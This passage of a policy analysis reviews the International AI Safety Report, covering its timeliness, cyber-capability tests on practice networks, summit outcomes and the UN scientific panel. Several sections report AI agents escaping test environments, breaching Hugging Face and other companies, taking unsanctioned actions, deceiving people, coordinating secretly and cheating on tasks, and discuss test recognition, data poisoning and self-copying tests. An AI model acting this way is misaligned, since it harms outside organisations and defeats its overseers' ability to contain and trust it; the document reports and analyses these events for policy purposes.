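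Both concerns can be correct. An experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour may overstate how often it occurs, while a routine safety test of the same model may understate it. A synthesis that includes both kinds of study then has errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The writers would do better to report the two kinds separately.

### "Current systems lack the capabilities"

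Test recognition matters most for the risk that Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. The section mainly covers "active" loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control. It mostly leaves out the "passive" kind, in which people hand over more and more decisions because they rely on AI too much, which could happen without any system evading oversight.

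The executive summary of the 2026 Report states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. The 2025 Report attributed the same judgement to a broad consensus, whereas the 2026 summary presents it as fact. An official who reads the summary will want to know what supports the judgement.

The section presents evidence that agents couldn't work independently for long. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't deal with unexpected obstacles. The First Key Update cites a test in a simulated small software company, where the best agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks such as gathering information and sending emails.

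The section also cites tests by AISI of the steps a model would need to copy itself to new computers. The models did well on some steps but couldn't reliably complete others, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world, and that current systems were not robust enough to do so.

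This evidence supported the conclusion reasonably well at the time, but parts of it were already old. The section's chart of AISI's results covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while the 2026 Report elsewhere lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as examples of general-purpose AI. The writers should have been as cautious about old models here as they were when discussing biology, because a reassuring result from an old model could lead a government to prepare too late.

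Agents had also been getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues looked at why two OpenAI models failed. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed runs. The newer o1 did so in only 2 of 32, even though the tasks it failed were harder. But o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8. An official who read only that agents couldn't cope with obstacles would not have learned that one type of failure was quickly becoming less common.

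The statement that current systems lack these capabilities is hardest to reconcile with the next sentence of the executive summary, where Bengio and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities could go undetected in tests. In the section on current capabilities, they also warn that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something. If both warnings are right, the evidence could more easily justify saying that tests have not found these capabilities than that current systems lack them.

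The section doesn't spell out a good answer, which is that the capabilities missing in 2025 were too large for models to hide. AI companies and their customers were trying hard to make agents work independently for days, because such agents would be worth a great deal of money, but the agents kept failing at ordinary jobs. To conceal the ability, a model would have had to fail at paid work as well as in safety tests. This argument is weaker for narrower skills, such as breaking into computer systems, which few customers ask a model to use.

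A more accurate sentence would have been: "In tests and everyday use up to late 2025, no system could work independently for long enough to pose this risk, but tests may have missed some of the skills involved." The cutoff date would soon have mattered, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

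## Keeping the Report current

The 2025 Report included evidence published up to 5 December 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025, so its newest evidence was already at least 55 days old. The 2026 Report included evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, at least 65 days after its newest evidence.

The year between editions causes a much longer delay. When the 2026 Report came out, 425 days had passed since the 2025 Report's cut-off date. An official who opened the 2025 Report on a random day between the two editions would, on average, have missed the latest eight months of research. METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grows by about a fifth in 55 days and fourfold in 425.

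Summits largely set this timetable. The 2025 Report came out just before the Paris summit, and the press release in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* places the 2026 Report before the summit in India. AI companies, however, announce results all year. If important results arrived at random times, about one in seven would come between a Report's cut-off date and its publication.

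### The Chair's note on o3

One such result came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced early test scores for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio responded with a two-page note at the front of the 2025 Report, under his own name. He also mentioned R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so he must have finished the note less than a month before publication.

Bengio reported that o3 did much better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests, including a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. He inferred that letting a model use more computing power on each problem might overcome some earlier limitations. This usually makes a model more expensive to run, but he pointed to R1 as a sign that costs were falling. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He asked readers of the Report's risk assessments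 to remember that AI had improved since the writers finished.

He declined to say how much any risk had changed, because nobody had published evidence of what o3 could do outside tests. He also noted that its abilities might help people defend against misuse.

The note has held up well. A year later, the 2026 Report attributed much of the recent progress to extra computing power while models are in use and to new training methods applied after a model's initial training. Bengio's caution about real-world use was justified too. The First Key Update reported that the scores of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps as o3 does, could fall by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. In another study, the best agent completed only 12% of open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip. The later success of o3 against virologists supported Bengio's view that scientific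 ability matters for biological risk, but it didn't show what a novice could do with the model.

The note's weakness is that it left readers to update the Report themselves. Readers of the cyberattacks section knew it might be out of date, but not which sentences were affected or by how much. Bengio called evidence on these questions an urgent priority for "the coming weeks and months", but the next publication in the series came 259 days later.

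### What the Key Updates added

Bengio introduced the Key Updates because, as he wrote in the foreword to the first, AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. Their timing didn't match this aim, since both came out in the last 111 days before the 2026 Report, the second only ten weeks before it. Even spacing would have produced a publication about every four months. The Australian Government's page on the Second Key Update, updated on 1 June 2026, still gave the number of Key Updates since January 2025 as two.

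The First Key Update covered capabilities and the risks they affect. It mainly reported the improvement that came with reasoning models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions, models from early 2024 scored below 5%, and the best score in August 2025 was about 26%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. The update also reported to governments that developers had added safeguards against biological misuse, almost four months before the 2026 Report did.

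The second update covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio and colleagues reported that an attacker may need to insert only 250 malicious documents into a model's training data to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts, regardless of the model's size. They also found that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A government could use that finding to estimate how soon a worrying ability would become freely available.

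#### A lighter review

The Expert Advisory Panel and the senior advisers contributed to both Key Updates, but fewer outsiders contributed to them than to the 2026 Report. The 2026 Report names 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and about 70 informal reviewers. The First Key Update thanks five people for comments, and the second thanks three. Neither lists a company or a civil society group as a reviewer.

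The Australian Government's page confusingly lists four Australian organisations as contributors. All four reviewed the 2026 Report, so the page may be describing the whole series.

Speed probably did reduce rigour somewhat, as in the First Key Update's treatment of Humanity's Last Exam. Bengio and colleagues cite a report by the research organisation FutureHouse whose title states that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. They use it only to support a general remark that tests have shortcomings. Later in the same paragraph they give the 26% score without mentioning the likely errors, and the sample question they print beside the scores is from chemistry. An outside reviewer who knew the exam might have caught this.

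Detail was also lost between the two updates. The October update distinguished Google DeepMind's early-warning alert from the inconclusive tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. The November update merged the three cases, although it cited the October update as its source.

But a fuller review does not reliably prevent such mistakes. The mistake about the 77% in DARPA's contest got past all the reviewers of the 2026 Report, while the overstatement about biological "uplift" did not. More reviewers seem to help most with tone and emphasis. There is time to check a number against its source even in a very fast update.

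### The tests that followed the 2026 Report

In the 2026 Report's section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of an attack but could not yet carry out a whole attack autonomously. Within three months, a model had done so in a simulation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on The Last Ones, a "cyber range", or practice network that testers build for a model to attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 out of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

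AISI cautioned that the network was small and weakly defended, that nobody was trying to stop the model, and that setting off an alarm carried no penalty. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack vulnerable systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment.

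*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month after that failure, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 out of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well: a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more informative, since no model had managed it before.

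The December results are much clearer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with a security firm, and that its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 74% under the same conditions.

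Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three test conditions that favoured the model: the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version. But a government worried about stolen models, or about open-weight models of similar ability, can't count on safeguards being in place.

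#### A breach during an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, AISI disclosed on 4 August that agents from the same two developers had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its cybersecurity evaluations and tried to deceive real people.

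The table compares the 2026 Report with these tests and incidents.

| Statement in the 2026 Report | What followed | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously | A model completed a simulated attack in April | Overtaken for weakly defended networks within three months |
| AI cannot reliably carry out long attack sequences | Two models solved a hardened range in every completed run | Overtaken by December |
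| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world | Agents breached Hugging Face | True when written, overtaken in July |
| Controlled tests give limited insight into real attacks | AISI's ranges had no active defenders | Held |
| It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more | The ranges tested attack only | Held |
| Models that undermine oversight usually fail in basic ways or get caught | Agents got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems | Partly overtaken, since people did find out |
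| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Agents escaped containment, but not beyond recovery | Held on a narrow reading |

The Report's statements about what AI could not do went out of date within months, while those about the limits of the evidence lasted. This is unsurprising in a field that is improving quickly, but it suggests that updates should focus on the statements about what AI can't do. The Report could also have put the cut-off date in each sentence about what AI "cannot yet" do, so that an official reading it in August would have known to check whether it was still true.

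The last statement in the table needs the most care because it was still defensible in August but would have misled a minister who was still relying on the executive summary. The breach fell far short of a loss of control that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI had published an account of it by mid-August. But the argument behind the statement had weakened. It relied partly on agents' failures at longer tasks, and by December GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's range lasted 42.6 hours. It also relied on agents' inability to combine several of the necessary abilities in the real world, and the agents that got out of their test environments had combined at least some of them.

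The breach also showed that a test can itself harm someone outside the laboratory, a possibility the 2026 Report had hardly considered. Bengio and colleagues treated evaluations mainly as a source of evidence. They warned that a model might hide a danger by exploiting loopholes in a test, but not that the test might cause harm. They listed trying out agents in restricted "sandboxed" environments as a way to find failures before wider use. They also placed cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so a cyberattack that no person intended does not fit neatly into either section. A faster update would have corrected the outdated statements, but the writers could have filled this gap in advance only by imagining this kind of accident.

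### The United Nations brief

The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach and loss of control, on 21 September 2026. The breach happened in July, so the brief came out 52 to 82 days later. The Report takes about that long just to go from its cut-off date to publication. The Panel's preliminary report, which Xinhua says was released on 1 July, came out too early to cover the breach.

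The brief also reaches a different conclusion from the 2026 Report. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that sufficient capabilities, the first of their three conditions for losing control, were still missing. According to the brief's title, key risk factors for loss of control "came together in 2026". Those factors can be present without an actual loss of control, but the change in emphasis is clear, and governments received the brief months before they could expect another full edition of the Report.

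The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, the UN's label for a text its editors have not finished. This saves time, but the wording may change after a government has quoted it. Accounts of a recent incident can change too. Hiscott and colleagues described the breach in one edition of their newsletter and added in the next, on 18 August, that the OpenAI agents had communicated and worked together beforehand. A brief published in July would have missed this cooperation, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to contain agents. Two months may therefore be close to the right delay for an incident of this kind.

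### Options for a faster channel

Rolling updates would keep the whole Report current by revising each section as evidence arrives. METR already does this with its web page on time horizons, but it is updating its own measurements. The Report's writers would have to weigh many people's results and get their wording reviewed. The 2026 Report had 32 nominated advisers and 24 senior advisers. If each spent half a day a month reviewing updates, that alone would take 336 working days a year. A text that keeps changing is also hard to cite in a law or a court case, unless the secretariat archives every version.

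Maintaining only the main findings, perhaps 20 sentences, each with a date, would take less work. The writers could agree in advance which result would make them reconsider each one. For the sentence about long attack sequences, the trigger might be a model that completes a realistic range in more than half of its attempts. AISI's result in May would have met that condition, and the writers could have revised the sentence before the summer. Such triggers only work for developments that somebody expects, and a list drawn up in February probably wouldn't have included a breach by agents under evaluation.

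Incident briefs, like the UN Panel's, cover unexpected events. They occupy a few experts for some weeks, but their larger drawback is that they draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. A brief on one breach can explain how it happened, but governments also need to know how many similar evaluations took place without a breach, and developers seldom publish that number. The first accounts often come from the company responsible, so a brief should make clear which facts someone outside the company has confirmed.

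The fastest option is for testers to brief governments directly. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it performed significantly below the most capable recent models in cyber tests. The assessment describes the download as still to come, so the institutes must have written it within about 11 days of the release. A reassuring result is useful before the download, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

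This speed comes from leaving out most of what the Report does, including comparing the result with other evidence and having experts from other countries review it. The institutes also depend on developers for early access to many models, and AISI has had to report problems in its own tests. Access to the results may also be unequal. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results on 1 December. According to Constantin's article, the model launched between those dates. British officials could have learned the result before the launch, while a ministry without a testing institute would have had to wait for the blog post. AISI could make access more equal by sending a short summary to every member of the Expert Advisory Panel on the same day, though developers might then share less with it.

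The Chair can also brief governments in person. On 23 September, two days after the UN brief, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Bengio also argued that AI companies offered no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they acknowledged. The 2026 Report is milder, describing safeguards as improving but significantly limited. A speech can reach the most powerful governments at once, but listeners may not know how to tell the Chair's opinions from findings that others have reviewed.

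A good first step for the Report would be to repeat between editions what Bengio did in January 2025. A two-page note in May 2026 could have listed the sentences on cyberattacks that AISI's tests had made out of date, and another in August could have done the same for loss of control. Each note would have taken a few days to write and needed a quick check by the people who ran the tests.

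## Use by the AI summits and the United Nations

The summit dates set the Report's timetable, so governments receive each main version shortly before their representatives adopt a joint text on AI. This timing has had little visible effect on the texts. Governments mentioned the Report in the texts from Seoul in 2024 but not in those from Paris in 2025 or New Delhi in 2026, and they did not cite any of its findings as the reason for a commitment at any of the three summits.

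| Summit | Days from publication to opening | Who adopted the text | Is the Report named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 4 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes, in an annex and in the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | 12 | France, India and others, without the United States or the United Kingdom | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 13 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No |

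### Seoul: a promise to use the Report

The leaders' main text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), doesn't mention the Report. In an annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), however, they affirmed that they intended to use assessments such as the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is a promise of instrumental use, and neither of the later summits went as far, but "where appropriate" leaves each government free to decide when the promise applies.

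A day later, ministers from a larger group of countries, which did not include China, adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they "note" the publication of the interim report and look forward to the final report before the Paris summit. In diplomatic texts, "note" expresses less approval than "welcome", because a government can note a document without agreeing with any of it.

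The ministers also described two severe risks. A model might help people outside governments to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The interim report also covered misuse and loss of control, but the ministers may not have taken either risk from it. It had come out only days earlier, and governments had already named misuse and problems of control in the Bletchley Declaration six months before. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel had seen drafts and could have passed on a finding, though the statement doesn't credit anything specific to the interim report.

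One of the ministers' plans, which depended heavily on test results, was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe without safeguards. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the week of the summit, the OECD and AISI held a panel on such thresholds at a satellite conference. A year later, the 2026 Report found that developers' safety frameworks still typically set no numerical limits on risk.

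### Paris: the Report on the margins

The UK government's press release for the 2025 Report was titled *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. In it, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said that the Report's insights would inform crucial discussions at the summit and that the work should continue in the long term.

Bengio presented the 2025 Report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on 6 February, four days before the summit opened in the Grand Palais, according to AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He presented it again on the summit's second day, at a conference organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique with Microsoft and other partners. He was scheduled to speak for ten minutes at 5.45 pm, between a former French prime minister and a panel discussion, according to the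 conference programme (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). Heads of state and government met separately that day. The official week ran from the science conference to the leaders' plenary, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page.

The announcements that drew attention were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion investment fund. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that restricting AI development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

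The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reaffirmed support for a UN scientific panel on AI, but did not mention the Report. The United States and the United Kingdom, which hosts the Report's secretariat, refused to sign. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The Report covers national security at length. Many observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

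#### Sidelined, or never meant to lead?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes as one of the AI safety researchers the summit disappointed, argues in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers cut risk out rather than just giving it a lower priority. Researchers and companies presented new security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the 2025 Report took place in a back room. He isn't a neutral witness, since he later reviewed the 2026 Report informally, but other accounts describe a similar mood. A summit report on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the 2025 Report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's preference for "tools not rules". It adds that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL:DR" (too long; didn't read), a fair complaint about a 298-page report.

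On the other reading, the Report was never meant to set the agenda. Its rules forbid recommendations, including on what leaders should sign, and a host country chooses its own themes. France's priorities had also changed well before the Report came out and before Donald Trump's re-election. Kraus traces the change to 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI, and links it to the rise of the French AI company Mistral. Similar changes followed at the G7, NATO and the Munich Security Conference, so a better-placed Report would probably not have reversed the trend.

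The dates support the second reading for the statement. The draft in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) is dated 30 January, one day after the 2025 Report came out, so negotiators had settled on most of a text before anyone outside the review process could have read the Report's 298 pages. But the word "sidelined" seems fair for the programme, because the organisers had known since Seoul that the Report was coming, and giving its Chair half an hour in front of the delegates would have committed no government to anything.

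To influence a negotiated text, findings have to reach governments before drafting starts. Publishing the Report three months before a summit would allow that, but the evidence would be older by the time the summit opened. The 2026 Report's newest evidence was 78 days old when the New Delhi summit opened, and would have been about 155 days old with publication three months ahead. At the growth rate METR estimates, AI agents would by then have been completing tasks about two-thirds longer than those the Report described, instead of about 30% longer. Sending the draft executive summary to summit negotiators when it goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, marked as a draft, would have fewer drawbacks.

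### New Delhi: agreement without safety

Ashwini Vaishnaw, technology minister of India, which hosted the next summit, supported the Report in a foreword to its 2026 edition. He wrote that safety and security remained critical priorities, and singled out evaluations of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a test gives a certain result. He also noted that risk management was immature and had significant evidence gaps. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in another foreword that the summit would showcase the Report.

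The declaration that governments adopted two weeks later, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), names neither the Report nor the UN Panel. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in it, whereas "Safety" was the first heading in the Seoul ministers' statement.

The declaration covers only half of what Vaishnaw raised in his foreword. Its passages on affordable AI resources and open-source applications match his requests for access to computing power and for openness, but nothing in it corresponds to his thresholds, if-then commitments or evidence gaps. Even the matching passages probably didn't come from the Report, because India had built the summit around access and development from the start.

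The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the Report's subject. In it, governments recognise industry-led voluntary measures and the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. The Commons could help a country without a testing institute. But if it offers benchmarks without explaining what each one leaves out, countries that use them will face the same evaluation gap.

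AI companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes them as a voluntary framework that promotes inclusive, multilingual and privacy-focused AI. The emphasis on languages fits the 2026 Report's finding that models did far better on questions about life in the United States than on questions about Ethiopia. But Indian officials would have known without the Report that AI works less well outside English, so this is weak evidence that the commitments drew on it.

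#### The price of 92 signatures

The number and range of countries that signed the declaration help to explain its contents. According to Brookings, the signatories included China and every member of the G7, among them the United States, which had not signed in Paris. India delayed the release by a day to collect as many signatures as possible, according to eNCA (2026). The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. A text that he could sign the next day was unlikely to commit anyone to act on an expert assessment.

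This bargain has some merit. Cash and colleagues found that including more parties can make a process more legitimate, and a text with 92 signatories gives many poorer countries a place that the Seoul leaders' declaration did not. Fortune (2026) nevertheless judged the week strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found "gaping silences" in the Delhi declaration.

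Bengio warned at an event in the city that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years, not decades. The event was run by AI Safety Connect, whose co-founder Cyrus Hodes told Asianet Newsable that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these meetings and, he feared, from their agendas. The summits' titles have changed from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in New Delhi.

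### A research agenda from Singapore

The Report has had a clearer effect on researchers than on heads of government. After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that trying to steer the summits back to safety would be a mistake. He wanted separate processes for security risks and suggested that Singapore could bridge East and West. In April 2025, Singapore held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, where participants drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that explicitly builds on the Report.

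The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026, after another meeting in May. It describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab.

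The complement consists in saying which research matters most, which the Report's passages on evidence gaps do not. Some of the priorities match gaps in the 2026 Report closely:

| Gap in the 2026 Report | Priority in the 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|
| Few uplift studies of recent models, and no agreement on how much help would be dangerous | Uplift studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk |
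| Models increasingly recognise tests | Evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is in one |
| Outsiders have limited access to developers' systems | Secure access for independent testers |
| Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove | Worst-case tests before release, including deliberate retraining for harm |

The 2025 edition of the Consensus grouped research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for AI failures and misuse that were not prevented. The 2026 Report had given that subject its own section five months earlier. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues attribute the addition to the growing number of incidents, so the Report may have had little influence on it.

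The Report's influence on the Consensus is hard to isolate because several people have worked on both. Bengio sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. Two of its three lead writers are Stephen Casper, who writes for the Report, and Sören Mindermann, the Report's former scientific adviser. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, is a contributor to the Consensus. They would probably have held similar views about research without the Report, but it gave them a shared inventory of what was known, so participants in the Singapore meetings did not have to agree on one first.

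The Consensus also goes further than the Report's rule on recommendations allows. It says it is not a policy document, but it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. This gives officials part of the practical conclusion that the Report withholds. The next evidence of use would be funding, for example if a ministry or foundation paid for large uplift studies because they are on the list.

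### How the UN Panel came about

While the summits were losing interest in the Report, the United Nations was setting up its own scientific body. Member states agreed on the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established the UN Panel in 2025 by resolution 79/325. The resolution gives the Panel a regular audience of governments, which the Report has never had. According to a UN transcript of the co-chairs' briefing to the Assembly, its president, Annalena Baerbock, explained that the Panel updates the Assembly up to twice a year.

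The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and then voted against the appointments, joined only by Paraguay. The US representative called the Panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly does not normally need to vote on such appointments, and had filled two posts on another UN body without a vote at the start of the same meeting.

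Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank. A public dispute like this would be less likely over the Report, because its Chair appoints the writers himself. But this also gives governments no occasion to raise a conflict of interest openly.

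The United Kingdom voted in favour, and its representative urged the new members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. This was sensible advice, and the British government could speak from experience because it had published rules for the Report in 2024.

The Panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs at their first meeting on 3 March, according to the United Nations. They published their preliminary report on 1 July to have it ready for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. The Panel's mandate, like the Report's, is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, is not bound by that mandate, and at the launch he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This may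 be a good division of roles, since a political leader can draw a conclusion from the evidence without the scientists having to endorse it.

### Do the two bodies duplicate each other?

| | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in seven domains |
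| People | Over 100 experts, about 30 of them writers | 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions |
| Governments' part | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | All member states can vote on the membership |
| Main occasion | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

In describing what makes it unique, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls other assessments of AI valuable but limited by geography, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity. The passage does not name the Report, but all three limits apply to the Report to some degree. Most UN members have no nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel, the 2026 edition narrowed its scope, and it has no permanent host institution. The 2026 Report explicitly states that it aims to complement the UN Panel.

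The Panel covers the subjects the Report dropped, along with children's rights and culture. It notes, for example, that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that models are more likely to produce unsafe outputs in languages with little training data than in English. These findings matter to many governments whose situation the 2026 Report barely covers.

The Panel's preliminary report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report on advanced AI. It describes the same evidence dilemma, under the same name, the same imbalance of information between developers and outsiders, and the same difficulty with models that recognise tests. Some of the overlap was useful because it updated earlier figures. The First Key Update had put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 26% in August 2025, and by the Panel's report it had reached 45%. The Panel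 also gave a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, while the 2026 Report had based its projections on seven months.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers each subject much more briefly than the 2026 Report, which leaves less room for caveats. Security, systems and the environment share about three pages of the Panel's findings, while the 2026 Report has seven pages on cyberattacks alone. The Panel writes in its chapter on the evidence that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice". Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had stressed in the 2026 Report that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of such behaviour, mostly in laboratories. New evidence could account for part of the difference, but an official who read both would have trouble telling how much.

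Some duplication between the Panel and the Report is worthwhile, because a government that has no connection with the Report, or regards it as British, may accept the same finding from the Panel, whose members it helped to appoint. At least three of the Panel's 40 members worked on the 2026 Report: Bengio, and the senior advisers Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir. They can bring its findings to a forum that reaches every member state. However, neither body can count on US support. The United States voted against the Panel's membership and has no nominee among the 2026 Report's advisers, although two American scientists sit on the Panel in a personal capacity.

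Duplication is wasteful when two teams separately assess the same technical studies. The Panel could avoid this by taking the Report as its starting point on advanced AI, citing it openly, and adding only newer evidence and any disagreements. The Panel's writers would then have more time for subjects that nobody else summarises for governments. The September brief on loss of control suggests that the Panel has not adopted this approach.

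### A third edition and a permanent home

The British government has made only temporary arrangements for the Report. In a January 2025 press release, it said that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025 and that it expected discussions in forums including the UN and the network of AI safety institutes to inform the choice of a long-term host. Bengio was still Chair a year later. The forewords to the 2026 Report, by Bengio and the British and Indian ministers, do not give a date for a third edition or name a permanent host.

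The next AI summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil society organisations. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's website. If the Report is published just before the summit, as usual, governments could receive two assessments of AI in the same year, both led by Bengio.

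Moving the Report into the UN would give it a permanent host and a worldwide audience, but would also tie it to an institution whose work on AI the United States opposes. Most of the companies whose models the Report assesses are American. Those companies review its drafts voluntarily and could stop. Leaving the Report with AISI would keep it close to technical experts, but any British government could end the arrangement in a single budget.

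A formal agreement between the Report and the Panel might be enough for now. The Report would remain a separate technical assessment, funded by several governments for a fixed number of years. The Panel would receive the Report's drafts and present its findings to the General Assembly. Bengio is well placed to arrange this while he leads both. The Panel's current members serve only until February 2029, and his successors may find it harder to agree.

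## Use by national governments and legislatures

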